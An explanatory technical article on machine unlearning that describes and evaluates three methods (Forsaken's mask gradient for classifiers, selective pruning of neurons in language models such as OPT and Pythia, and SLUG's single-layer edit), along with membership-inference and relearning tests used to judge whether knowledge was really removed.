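# Removing knowledge from AI models by changing one layer or switching off neurons: SLUG, selective pruning and Forsaken

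## What unlearning is, and what a layer and a neuron are

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge, example or skill, without retraining it from scratch. Many unlearning methods adjust the whole model. A smaller group tries to find and edit only the part that holds the unwanted knowledge, which may be a single layer or a set of neurons. Three methods use versions of this idea. Forsaken (2020) makes classifiers forget chosen training examples, although it adjusts every parameter. Selective pruning (2024) switches off neurons in language models. SLUG (2025), short for Single Layer Unlearning Gradient, changes one weight matrix in models that connect images with text.

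### Why remove knowledge, and why not simply retrain

Privacy is the oldest motive for unlearning. Models trained on web text memorise personal details, and laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people the right to have their data deleted. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, give the example of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. A large language model (LLM) may answer questions about that person, who may want it to stop. Copyright holders have a similar complaint. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, cite lawsuits by several newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft. They also mention a 15 million euro privacy fine that Italy imposed on OpenAI in 2024 and a court later overturned.

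Unlearning can also target dangerous skills. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) introduced selective pruning in *Dissecting Language Models*, where they removed the ability to write computer code as a low-risk stand-in for harmful skills such as manipulation. A privacy request usually names particular records, but nobody can list the documents that taught a model to program.

If the records to be forgotten are known, the cleanest way to remove their influence is to delete them and train the model again. Anything the retrained model knows comes from the remaining data, so it serves as the standard of comparison. Because training is partly random, Xu and colleagues define exact unlearning as a procedure that produces the same distribution of models as retraining would. Matching a retrained model's answers on a finite list of prompts does not meet that definition.

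Retraining takes a lot of time and computing. In *Learn to Forget*, the Forsaken paper, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) needed about 18 minutes to retrain an image classifier with fewer than 15 million parameters, while Forsaken took 15 seconds. An LLM learns from trillions of words or word pieces, and each deletion request would mean repeating the whole training run. Pochinkov and Schoots cite several older unlearning methods that use 2% to 9% of the computing needed for retraining, and they consider even that a lot for an LLM.

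### Forget set, retain set and gradient

An unlearning method usually works from two datasets. The forget set represents what the model should lose, and the retain set represents what it should keep. If a request names training examples, those examples are the forget set. If it names a skill, someone has to choose a sample that represents the skill. Pochinkov and Schoots, for example, use code from GitHub as one forget set, and general text with most of the code filtered out as the matching retain set. The choice of retain set matters because the method does not directly protect anything that set leaves out.

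Studies of LLMs often take their forget sets from two benchmarks. TOFU has 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Researchers first train a model on these pairs, so they can also make, with little compute, a comparison model that was never trained on the authors in the forget set. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) uses four-choice questions on topics close to hazardous knowledge as a proxy, to avoid publishing the hazardous knowledge itself.

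The loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on some data, and ordinary training lowers it. Unlearning has to keep one loss low while raising another. Cai, Tan and Asif (2025), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, write the goal as

minimise L_retain(θ) − α · L_forget(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and α sets how much the forgetting counts. Because of the minus sign, a higher forget loss makes the whole expression smaller. Xu and colleagues give a more general form, with an optional penalty for moving far from the original parameters. The two losses pull against each other, since the same parameters serve both sets. Nor does the bare formula say when the forget loss is high enough, and a method that just keeps pushing it up can damage everything else the model writes.

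The gradient of a loss has one number per parameter, which measures how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Ordinary training moves the parameters against the gradient to reduce the loss. Gradient ascent, probably the simplest unlearning method, computes the gradient on the forget set and moves the parameters along it to increase the loss.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all LLMs are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token the model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can include information about the word "it" refers to. The feed-forward block then works on each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their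 results to the vector, and after the last layer the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Picture the feed-forward block as a wall of lamps, each with its own sensor. A neuron is one lamp. Its incoming weights fix what the sensor responds to, its activation is how brightly the lamp burns, and its outgoing weights are the colour of the light. The block's output is the mixture of all the light on the wall. In symbols, leaving out some constants,

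FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the token's vector, kᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i, and vᵢ holds its outgoing weights. The function f turns negative values into zero or, in some models, into values close to zero. Pruning a neuron fixes its activation at zero, usually by zeroing its weights, which removes its term from the sum.

Attention blocks also have inner activations. Pochinkov and Schoots count each coordinate of these activations as a neuron and prune it in the same way, although no function f cuts off its negative values.

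### Why people expected to find knowledge in feed-forward neurons

The expectation comes largely from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They noticed that the formula above has almost the same form as a key-value memory, a look-up table that compares an input with stored keys and returns the values for the best matches. On their account, a neuron's incoming weights are a key that detects some pattern in the text, and its outgoing weights are a value that makes certain next words more likely. Feed-forward blocks also hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, so they have plenty of room for knowledge.

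Geva and colleagues examined what individual neurons respond to in a language model trained on Wikipedia text, with 16 layers and 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns the passages shared, and found at least one for every neuron. In the lower layers these were mostly surface patterns, such as passages that all ended in the word "substitutes". In the higher layers they were more often topics, and one neuron in the top layer responded to text about television shows.

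The evidence for the values is weaker. The researchers converted each neuron's outgoing weights into a ranking of the vocabulary, then checked whether the top word was the one that followed the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. In the lowest ten layers it almost never was. In higher layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most neurons still had no match.

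The same paper gives a reason to doubt that switching off a few neurons would remove a fact cleanly. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the block's highest-scoring word was not the highest-scoring word of any single neuron in it. The block's output combines contributions from hundreds of neurons, so a fact could be spread over many of them, and each also contributes to many other outputs. Knowing what a neuron responds to also doesn't show what the model would lose if that neuron were switched off.

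The account became popular anyway. Pochinkov and Schoots give it as a reason for pruning inside feed-forward blocks, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the block as a module that retrieves knowledge and typically has four times as many neurons as the token's vector has numbers.

### Three kinds of edit and two meanings of "layer"

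Selective pruning picks neurons that are more active on the forget set than on the retain set and sets their weights to zero. SLUG moves the weights of one layer along a gradient that it computes only once, without switching off any neurons. Forsaken learns a change to all the parameters, with a penalty that keeps the change small. Liu and colleagues use the term "neuron masking" in the subtitle of the Forsaken paper and call the learned change a "mask gradient". Both terms are misleading, because Forsaken does not fix any neuron at zero.

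Most LLM papers use "layer" to mean a transformer layer, which contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, but SLUG uses it to mean a single weight matrix. One example is the output projection of an attention block, which mixes the block's results before they are added to the token's vector. By Geva and colleagues' parameter count, a transformer layer with vectors of length d has about 12d² weights, and the attention output projection has d² of them, or about one twelfth. Cai and colleagues report that the layer SLUG changes in one version of CLIP, a model that scores how well images and captions match, has 1.05 million of the model's 151 million parameters.

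Finding that one SLUG layer was enough is therefore no evidence of how many transformer layers would need editing in an LLM. Cai and colleagues say they did not explore LLMs. They tested LLaVA, which contains an LLM, but edited only the part that processes images.

| Method | What it changes | Models in the founding paper's tests | LLMs edited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forsaken, Liu and colleagues | All parameters, by a learned and penalised change | Image classifiers, small text classifiers, logistic regression, support vector machines, one small recurrent language model | No |
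| Selective pruning, Pochinkov and Schoots | Chosen neurons, set to zero | The language models OPT, Galactica and Pythia (up to 6.9 billion parameters), the masked-text model RoBERTa, Vision Transformer image classifiers | Yes |
| SLUG, Cai and colleagues | One weight matrix, or one per target when removing several | CLIP, the image generator Stable Diffusion (its text encoder), LLaVA-1.5 (its vision encoder) | No |

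### Suppression, erasure and how to tell them apart

Unlearning can suppress knowledge, which keeps it out of the model's outputs but leaves it in the model, or erase it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a stage in between, where the knowledge is weaker and partly recoverable, and classes most gradient-based methods as suppression. Suppression might be enough for a company that wants its chatbot to stop discussing a private person, but it is a poor safeguard for a model that has dangerous knowledge and whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

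Forget accuracy, the share of the forget set that the model still gets right, is the most common measure and the easiest to lower without removing the knowledge. A low score shows that the outputs have changed, but Maini and colleagues point out that a model may decline to answer a question while still containing the answer, and that an edit may work only for the wording of the test. On four-choice questions like those in WMDP, a model that knew none of the answers would still score about 25% by guessing.

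Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from 20 equally likely ones. Perplexity picks up partial losses of knowledge or skill that accuracy misses, and it suits broad skills such as coding. However, it still measures only outputs, and it depends on the exact wording. A model can assign a low probability to the original sentence and still give the true answer a higher probability than a false one. TOFU therefore also compares the probability of a paraphrased correct answer with those of several wrong answers.

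Membership inference, which is closer to the privacy question, is used to guess from a model's behaviour, often its confidence, whether an example was in the training data. These guesses can be wrong. Liu and colleagues retrained an image classifier from scratch without a chosen set of images, and their membership test still flagged about 15% as many of them as training data as it had before. In LLMs, the score can also mislead in the other direction. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that it sometimes fell below chance during unlearning and rebounded after some retraining, even in models that never regained their lost abilities.

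A relearning test checks more directly for suppressed knowledge. The tester briefly retrains the edited model and measures how quickly the knowledge returns. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret that a test model had memorised came back within one to three training steps, regardless of which of four places the edit had targeted. Some things are quick to learn from scratch, however, so the fair comparison is with a model that never had the knowledge. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) cites an experiment of this kind, in which a model that once had a skill was trained to behave like one that had never learned it, but still relearned the skill faster than the comparison model.

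The outcome also depends on the retraining data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) applied gradient ascent to TOFU and then retrained the model on harmless text. Text on the same topic restored nothing even after many steps, while sentences with a similar grammatical structure restored the forgotten keywords after a few. If knowledge returns faster than a model that never had it can learn it, that is good evidence that it was only suppressed, but a failure to return is weaker evidence of removal because the tester may have retrained on the wrong text.

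## Forsaken (2020): making a classifier forget chosen training examples

Forsaken subtracts a learned number from each of the model's parameters. Liu and colleagues call these numbers the mask gradient and put "neuron masking" in the paper's title, but the method doesn't switch off any neurons. In an earlier version, subtitled "Memorization Elimination for Neural Networks", they used the more accurate name "dummy gradient".

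Forsaken is meant for data uploaded by accident, such as a private photo or bank password that someone includes when contributing data to a shared model. Such data is out-of-distribution, meaning it doesn't belong to the task the model is learning, but the model may memorise it anyway. In one experiment, the researchers added 200 mislabelled pictures from the image collection STL-10 to the training data of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Using a membership test, they identified 168 of the 200 as training data.

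### How Forsaken learns the mask gradient

A classifier outputs a probability for each class. It tends to be more confident about images it was trained on than about new ones, and Forsaken is designed to remove that extra confidence.

Forsaken first estimates how the model treats data it wasn't trained on. For accidental uploads, Liu and colleagues collect other data from outside the task, such as pictures of letters for a model that recognizes handwritten digits. They run 1,000 of these examples through the model, group them by the class the model assigns, and average the probabilities within each group. These averages form the target distribution P. To forget ordinary training examples, they compute P from the test set.

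The mask gradient μ starts as small random values. Forsaken subtracts it from the parameters θ, runs the forget set through the altered model, and measures how far the resulting probabilities are from P. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Forsaken then adjusts μ to reduce

KL(P, f_{θ−μ}(x)) + λ Σᵢ ωᵢ |μᵢ|

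over the examples x in the forget set, where f_{θ−μ}(x) is the altered model's list of probabilities for x. The second term is an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the changes and so favours small ones. λ sets its overall strength. The weight ωᵢ is larger for parameters whose change would do more harm to the retained data, so the learning pushes the edit towards parameters that the other data depends on less. This is as close as Forsaken comes to localisation, and even so no parameter is off limits.

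After tens of rounds, Forsaken permanently subtracts the final μ. Stopping in time matters because further rounds barely increase forgetting but keep lowering the model's accuracy.

The mask gradient has the same shape as an ordinary training gradient, so the method suits federated learning, where users keep their data and send only gradients to a central server. A user who wants something forgotten can learn μ on their own device, multiply it by the batch size and divide it by the learning rate. The server's usual update reverses that scaling and subtracts exactly μ, so the server needs no special procedure. It would also have trouble identifying which user had asked for the deletion.

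### The forgetting rate

To count forgotten examples, Liu and colleagues built what they call a membership oracle. They split each dataset in half, trained the real model on one half and a "shadow" model on the other. Since they knew which examples the shadow model had trained on, they could train a further classifier to recognise training data from the probabilities alone. They then applied this oracle to the real model before and after unlearning, and defined the forgetting rate as

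FR = (AF − BF) / BT

Before unlearning, the oracle classifies BT of the forget examples as training data and BF as unseen data. AF is the number it classifies as unseen after unlearning. In the STL-10 experiment, BT was 168 and BF was 32. A forgetting rate of 97.62% means that AF rose to 196, so 164 of the 168 images first classified as training data were now classified as unseen. Retraining from scratch without the 200 forget images changed the classification of only 157 of the 168, or 93.45%.

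| Training data | Examples to forget | Recognised before (of 200) | FR, retraining | FR, Forsaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mislabelled STL-10 images | 168 | 93.45% | 97.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | Unrelated images | 176 | 94.89% | 98.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unrelated images | 117 | 96.58% | 95.73% |
| IMDB film reviews | Customer reviews | 195 | 94.36% | 98.46% |
| Reuters, 35 topics | Articles on 11 other topics | 192 | 94.79% | 96.35% |
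| News, 15 topics | Articles on 5 other topics | 162 | 95.06% | 97.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Its own images | 167 | 85.32% | 88.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | Its own images | 191 | 94.24% | 87.96% |
| IMDB | Its own reviews | 151 | 84.77% | 94.04% |
| Reuters | Its own articles | 160 | 83.13% | 86.25% |
| News | Its own articles | 172 | 85.47% | 90.12% |

Forsaken scored higher than retraining in nine of the eleven cases, and both exceptions involved CIFAR-100. Its rates were lower for ordinary, in-distribution examples, which are harder to separate from the data the model keeps because they resemble it.

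These numbers come from oracles that were right 83% of the time in the STL-10 experiment and 75% of the time in the one on IMDB with customer reviews. Forsaken and retraining differ by seven images in the STL-10 experiment, so the gap may reflect the oracle's errors as much as any real difference.

### What it means to beat retraining

Retraining left out the 200 images, so the oracle is wrong when it still classifies some of them as training data. A model that has learned what ships look like can be very confident about a ship that was not in its training data. Liu and colleagues give essentially this explanation. They write that Forsaken targets all the information the model holds in connection with the examples, general or specific, and loses a little more accuracy as a result.

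Scoring better than retraining on this measure may therefore not be an improvement. Forsaken tries to make the forgotten examples look unseen, but the goal of exact unlearning is a model that could have come from training without them. If the retained data alone would have made the model confident about an image, removing that confidence takes it further from the retrained model. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that error on the forget set should match that of a model that never saw the examples, and can easily be too high. Overshooting can even reveal which examples were forgotten. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) calls this the "Streisand effect", after the way an attempt to hide something can draw attention to it.

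An unlearned model can make forgotten images look unseen and still differ clearly from a retrained model. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, tested these two aims separately on CIFAR-10 classifiers. One of their methods removes the smallest weights and then continues training on the retain set. When they attacked the resulting model, they could tell forgotten images from never-seen ones only 54.4% of the time, barely better than chance, but they could tell its outputs from a retrained model's 81.1% of the time. They did not test Forsaken, but a model with a high forgetting rate could likewise still differ from a retrained one.

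### Speed, lost accuracy and the penalty

Forsaken's greatest strength is its speed. Its running time depends on how many examples it must forget and hardly at all on the size of the training set. With CIFAR-10 and unrelated images, forgetting 50 examples took 4 seconds, 200 took 16 and 300 took 25. With a larger image dataset, retraining took 2,011 seconds, while Forsaken still took only 16.

In the cases where Liu and colleagues varied the penalty, their preferred setting lowered accuracy by about 2.7 to 4.6 percentage points, which is a large loss for forgetting 200 examples. On the larger dataset, retraining without the stray images improved accuracy by 2.1 points, while Forsaken lowered it by 3.1.

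The penalty keeps the loss from being much worse. For CIFAR-10 with unrelated images:

| Penalty | Forgetting rate | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.72% | 8.54 |
| Unweighted, λ = 1 | 87.75% | 3.50 |
| Weighted by ω, λ = 10 | 98.29% | 3.34 |
| Weighted by ω, λ = 100 | 78.97% | 1.13 |

An unweighted penalty preserves accuracy but reduces forgetting. Forsaken's weighted penalty preserves slightly more accuracy without reducing forgetting, which suggests that it matters where the model is changed. The pattern was weaker on Reuters articles, where the weighted penalty kept the forgetting rate at 96.35% but lost 4.61 points of accuracy, compared with 2.64 for the unweighted penalty.

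Accuracy also doesn't capture some of the damage to retained data. Liu and colleagues counted how many retained training examples stopped looking like training data, and the share ranged from 3% for film reviews to 20% for news. In the STL-10 experiment, it was 13% of half of CIFAR-10's training set (25,000 images), so forgetting 200 pictures changed how the model treats a few thousand others. This may be harmless, since a model that is less sure of its training data also leaks less about it.

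The rival methods did worse on this measure in most of the experiments. One of them, SISA, splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and retrains only the models whose shards contained the deleted data. With ten shards, it lost 14.8 points of accuracy in the STL-10 experiment and was hardly faster than full retraining, because the 200 deleted images were scattered across all ten. With one or two shards, though, it lost at most 1.1 points, less than Forsaken's 3.3, so Forsaken's clear advantage over SISA here is its speed.

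Liu and colleagues also tried to repair a classifier that had trained on deliberately mislabelled images. They took the target distribution from the original data with correct labels. Forsaken did not improve overall accuracy, but the classifier recognised more images of the affected class.

### Two further checks

The oracle in the main experiments uses only the model's output probabilities. A suppressed memory might still be detectable inside the model, so Liu and colleagues repeated the out-of-distribution tests with a white-box oracle, which can also use the model's internals. The forgetting rates stayed within about 1.3 percentage points of the earlier ones. This is evidence against the crudest kind of suppression, in which only the final answer changes. But the white-box test is still a membership test, and it can't show whether a little retraining would bring the memory back.

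The other check is the paper's only experiment on a language model. It used a small recurrent network (a two-layer LSTM) trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The researchers inserted 100 artificial sequences into the training text, then used Forsaken to remove them. They measured exposure, which is higher when the model assigns an inserted sequence a higher probability relative to other possible sequences of the same kind. An exposure of 10 means that the model rates only about one in a thousand alternatives as at least as likely, and the researchers consider extraction practically impossible below that level.

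Average exposure fell as the forgetting rate rose. Liu and colleagues conclude that a forgetting rate as low as 80% still protects against extraction, and they recommend a strong penalty unless someone needs stricter forgetting. However, the average over 100 sequences can be low even if a few remain easy to extract, which matters if those few are passwords. The result is also weak evidence about LLMs, which are far larger and have a different architecture.

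### Why membership tests can overstate forgetting

The most serious objection to the forgetting rate is that its oracle applies one rule to every example. Hayes and colleagues call this a population attack, and they list the Forsaken paper among the works that rely on one. A single rule can fail because some images are harder to classify than others. Suppose a model that never saw an odd picture would give its label a probability of 60%, and after unlearning the model gives it 90%. A rule that treats anything below 95% as unseen would count the picture as forgotten, but an attacker who knows that 60% is normal for this picture would suspect that the model had been trained on it.

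Hayes and colleagues built such an attacker, called U-LiRA. For each example, they collected many models that had trained on it and then unlearned it, and many that had never trained on it. They fitted a bell curve to each group's confidence on the example, then checked which curve better matched the confidence of the model under attack. For CIFAR-10, they trained 256 classifiers and ran unlearning on 40 forget sets for each, which made 10,240 unlearned models per method.

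The strongest population attack was right less than 55% of the time against the two best unlearning methods in the comparison, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. The researchers had also tried the kind of shadow-model attack used in the Forsaken paper, but it did worse than the population attack they report.

They did not run U-LiRA on Forsaken, so their results don't include a corrected forgetting rate for it. There is reason to expect a lower rate, because Forsaken moves every forgotten example towards the average profile of its class, whether the example is easy or unusual, and an attacker who treats each example separately has a good chance of detecting this. But the unlearning methods ranked in much the same order under both attacks, so the forgetting rate may be a fair guide to which method forgets more, even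 if it exaggerates how much each one forgets.

The problem was worse in a large language model. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on a small set of prompts and responses that included invented personal details, false statements and random strings, then tried to unlearn each kind with simple gradient methods. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher for everything except the random strings. Those became hard to detect after two passes of unlearning, but further passes overshot, giving the strings such low probability under the model that they stood out again.

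It also matters which examples the tester picks. Naderloui and colleagues looked for images that a model had memorised especially strongly and mixed them with ordinary ones in the forget set. On CIFAR-10, they compared how many forgotten images each attack identified while wrongly flagging only 1% of unseen ones. On the strongly memorised images, their per-example attack found on average almost 12 times as many as an average-case attack. For one unlearning method based on gradient ascent, they identified 6% when the forget set held only strongly memorised images and 23% when it was mixed. The stray images in the Forsaken experiments are probably strongly memorised, but they made up the whole forget set, which may be an easier case for unlearning.

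Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, question whether a membership test is the right tool. They argue that an oracle learns to separate training data from unseen data, while forgotten examples are a third group that need not resemble either. If the oracle fails to recognise them, that may only be because it wasn't trained on examples like them. Their alternative estimates what proportion of the forgotten examples' internal features look like those of unseen data. However, it treats the forgotten group as a mixture of the other two, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that forgotten examples are fundamentally different from both.

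Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, judge the forget set as a whole rather than one example at a time. They split it in half and test whether the model's outputs on the two halves are statistically related, as they tend to be when the model was trained on both. The test needs no retrained model, but it needs many examples. With sets of 400 CIFAR-10 images, it worked fairly well for one network and poorly for a smaller one. Forsaken's forget sets usually had only 200 examples.

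Even a perfect score would show protection only against an attacker who has the unlearned model but not the original. An attacker with both can compare them, and in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) such an attack was highly successful even on models that had not overfitted their training data. In federated learning, the server that applies Forsaken's mask gradient has both versions by default. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that older copies of the model retain the memory, and they leave the problem of access to those copies for future work.

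An attack can succeed even against a fully retrained model, so its success doesn't always mean that a method falls short of retraining. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack that sorts examples into unseen, forgotten and retained. On a small language model, Pythia-70m, the attack scored 74% after full retraining and 69% after gradient ascent on the same sentiment data. Retraining at least guarantees that the deleted examples had no part in making the new model. Liu and colleagues concede that they have no provable guarantee that Forsaken hides the indirect traces of what it removes.

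## Selective pruning (2024): switching off neurons to remove a skill from a language model

Unlike Forsaken, selective pruning switches neurons off, and it targets a whole skill instead of individual training examples. Pochinkov and Schoots record how active each neuron is on text that needs the skill and on text that mostly doesn't, then switch off the neurons that are most active on the first relative to the second. This needs no gradients or further training, so they could run all their experiments on one Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs.

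In the main test, the skill to remove is coding, and the retain set is the Pile, a large collection of general text, without its GitHub portion.

### Scoring each neuron

Most neurons have an activation of about zero on most inputs. Pochinkov and Schoots treat zero as a default that carries no information, so they call a neuron important to a dataset if its activations on that dataset often differ from zero. They try four ways of measuring this importance. The table applies each measure to two invented neurons over four tokens.

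| Importance measure | How to calculate it | Activations 0, 0, 0, 4 | Activations 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Share of tokens with a positive activation | 0.25 | 1 |
| Mean absolute value | Average activation, ignoring minus signs | 1 | 1 |
| Root mean square | Square root of the average squared activation | 2 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | Square root of the average squared distance from the mean | 1.73 | 0 |

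Frequency ignores how strong an activation is, and it doesn't suit attention neurons because no function cuts off their negative activations. The root mean square gives extra weight to rare, strong activations. The argument for the standard deviation comes from information theory. A neuron that always has the same activation carries no information about the input, even if that activation is far from zero.

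The choice of measure hardly mattered for feed-forward neurons in Meta's language model OPT, but mattered a lot in Galactica, another Meta model. The mean absolute value was the most reliable overall, and Pochinkov and Schoots used it in their main experiments. They rejected the KL divergence, which Forsaken uses, because it measures how much a neuron's activations differ between two datasets but not which dataset makes the neuron more active.

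The score of a neuron n compares its importance I on the two sets:

Score(n) = I(forget set, n) / (I(retain set, n) + ε)

Here ε is a small positive constant. It prevents division by zero, and it also stops nearly silent neurons from rising to the top of the ranking. Suppose three neurons have these mean absolute activations:

| Neuron | On code | On general text | Score without ε | Score with ε = 0.01 |
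|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.90 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.005 | 4.0 | 1.33 |

Without the constant, neuron C ranks first, although it has so little activity that pruning it would probably change very little. Adding the constant puts neuron A first. Neuron B is the most active of the three on code, but it scores lowest because it is even more active on general text.

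The score measures a neuron's activity, which is only a rough guide to what the model would lose without it. A neuron can be very active on code while barely affecting the model's predictions, either because its outgoing weights are small or because other neurons do the same job. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024), a follow-up by Pochinkov and others, reports that the neurons the score picked in a trained model partly overlapped with those it picked in an untrained one. An untrained model has no skills to locate, so some of the score must reflect how the two kinds of text differ as input. Code is full of brackets and indentation, and even random weights will respond to those differently from ordinary prose.

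### Which weights go to zero, and why in steps

To prune a feed-forward neuron, Pochinkov and Schoots set its incoming weights, its outgoing weights and its bias to zero. (The bias is a constant that the model adds before it calculates the activation.)

An attention block multiplies each token's vector by a "value" matrix, takes a weighted average of the results across tokens, and passes that average through the output projection. The attention neurons are the coordinates of that average. To prune one, Pochinkov and Schoots zero the row of the value matrix that produces it, the matching bias, and the column of the output projection that multiplies it. They also tried pruning the coordinates before the averaging and got almost identical results.

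The researchers did not edit the matrices that turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into predictions at the end, because the aim was only to remove a skill and editing them could block particular words in every context. They tried replacing a pruned attention neuron's activation with its average on the retain set, but this didn't work well in early tests.

After each round of pruning, they run the text through the altered model and recalculate all the scores, because transformers often have backup parts that become active only when another part stops working. A backup neuron for code might get a low importance score in the original model, then take over once the main neuron is pruned.

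Recalculating helped less than this argument suggests. In OPT-1.3B, which has 1.3 billion parameters, pruning in one step worked slightly better in the early stages, though the difference was close to random error. Later on, pruning more neurons with the one-step method sometimes unexpectedly improved the model's accuracy on code. A single round of scoring might therefore be enough for a light edit.

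Each round of scoring uses 100,000 next-token predictions, or roughly 100 texts according to *LLM Modularity*, Pochinkov's earlier report on the same line of experiments. Larger samples made the pruning more precise but proportionally slower.

### How well it removed code

The main experiments cover OPT, Galactica and Pythia, each in three sizes from about 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and RoBERTa, which fills in masked words. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned 2% of the feed-forward neurons in each of 50 steps, until none were left. This is further than anyone would prune a model in practice, but it shows the trade-off at every stage. Accuracy here means how often the model's top guess is right, for the next token or, with RoBERTa, for a masked word.

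Pruning OPT-6.7B could reduce its code accuracy by about 80% while reducing its general accuracy by 20%. Milder pruning reduced code accuracy by about 35% and general accuracy by 5%. These percentages are relative to the model's starting accuracy. For example, the smaller OPT-1.3B starts at 70% accuracy on code and 51% on general text, so falls of 80% and 20% would leave about 14% and 41%.

The gap looks larger when measured by perplexity. In OPT-6.7B, a 64-fold increase in perplexity on code came with a twofold increase on general text. OPT-1.3B starts with perplexities of about 6.5 on code and 12.5 on general text, so the same multiples would raise them to about 420 and 25. A model with a perplexity of 420 on code is close to useless for programming, but doubling perplexity on general text is serious damage too.

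The 5% setting is probably closer to what a developer could accept, but the model keeps most of its coding accuracy at that setting. *LLM Modularity* also warns that next-token prediction is only a proxy for skill, and that small changes in the loss can mean large changes in what a model can do. A 5% fall in general accuracy might therefore hide bigger losses on harder tasks, and a model that still predicts 65% as many code tokens correctly as before might no longer be able to write a working program.

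A model could score fairly well on Python code without understanding programming, because many tokens are easy to predict and the most common ones include line breaks, brackets and full stops. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore repeated the measurements without the 50 most common tokens and counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the model's top ten predictions. The pruning looked slightly more selective on this measure, which suggests it did more than disrupt punctuation.

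The result depends on how different the two datasets are. Pochinkov and Schoots also tried to remove Python while keeping other programming languages, which was harder. *LLM Modularity* compares the two cases using a separability score, which is 0% when the model loses both abilities at the same rate. For code against general text, the score was about 45–65% in smaller models and 65–75% in larger ones. For Python against code in general, it was 0–20% and 20–35%. In the smallest models, rating each neuron to choose which to switch off was almost no better at isolating Python than choosing neurons at random.

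The retain sets may make the method look slightly worse than it is. The Pile contains some code even outside its GitHub portion, and the general code dataset includes Python, so some of the loss on the retain sets is intended.

### Feed-forward or attention neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots also compared pruning feed-forward neurons with pruning attention neurons. For each model, they looked for the step at which the drop in code accuracy most exceeded the drop in general accuracy, because a bigger gap means more selective pruning.

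| Model | Largest gap, feed-forward neurons | Largest gap, attention neurons | Dropout in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 | 0.1 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 | 0.1 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 | 0.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 | None |

Feed-forward neurons were the better target in every model except Pythia, where feed-forward and attention neurons were about equal. This fits the idea that feed-forward blocks store knowledge while attention blocks do more general work, but that idea should also hold for Pythia, which is a standard transformer.

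Pruning whole attention heads was worse still. A head is a group of attention neurons that share the same weights for averaging across tokens. On the measure that skips common tokens, the gap was only 15 to 19 points for whole heads, compared with 35 to 38 for individual attention neurons. The score may be bad at finding the right heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that disabling just five heads out of more than a thousand can destroy a model's ability to do mathematics while leaving its general knowledge intact.

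The ranking also depends on which skill is removed and which is kept. When Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove general text ability and keep code, some of the attention methods did worse than random pruning. *LLM Modularity* suggests this may be because code contains comments in ordinary English, so a model needs some general language ability to stay good at code.

### The dropout explanation

Pochinkov and Schoots think Pythia may differ because its developers trained it without dropout. Dropout sets a random share of a network's activations to zero at each training step, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa all had a dropout rate of 0.1. Pochinkov and Schoots hypothesize that dropout makes each feed-forward neuron more specific to one task. If so, developers could make skills easier to remove later by adding dropout to attention neurons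 during training.

The finding surprised Pochinkov and Schoots. They had expected dropout to encourage spare copies of each ability, which would make skills harder to separate.

To support the hypothesis, they cite a 2023 blog post, *Superposition and Dropout* by Edoardo Pona. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. Pona trained tiny networks to compress a few artificial features into fewer neurons and then reconstruct them. With dropout, fewer features shared neurons, and in the smallest networks the features lined up with individual neurons. There was an exception when features differed in importance and many were present at once, and Pona suspected the effect would be more complex in transformers. *Dropout can create a privileged basis in the ReLU output model* describes similar toy networks, in which the effect changed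 with the dropout rate and the results on superposition were less conclusive.

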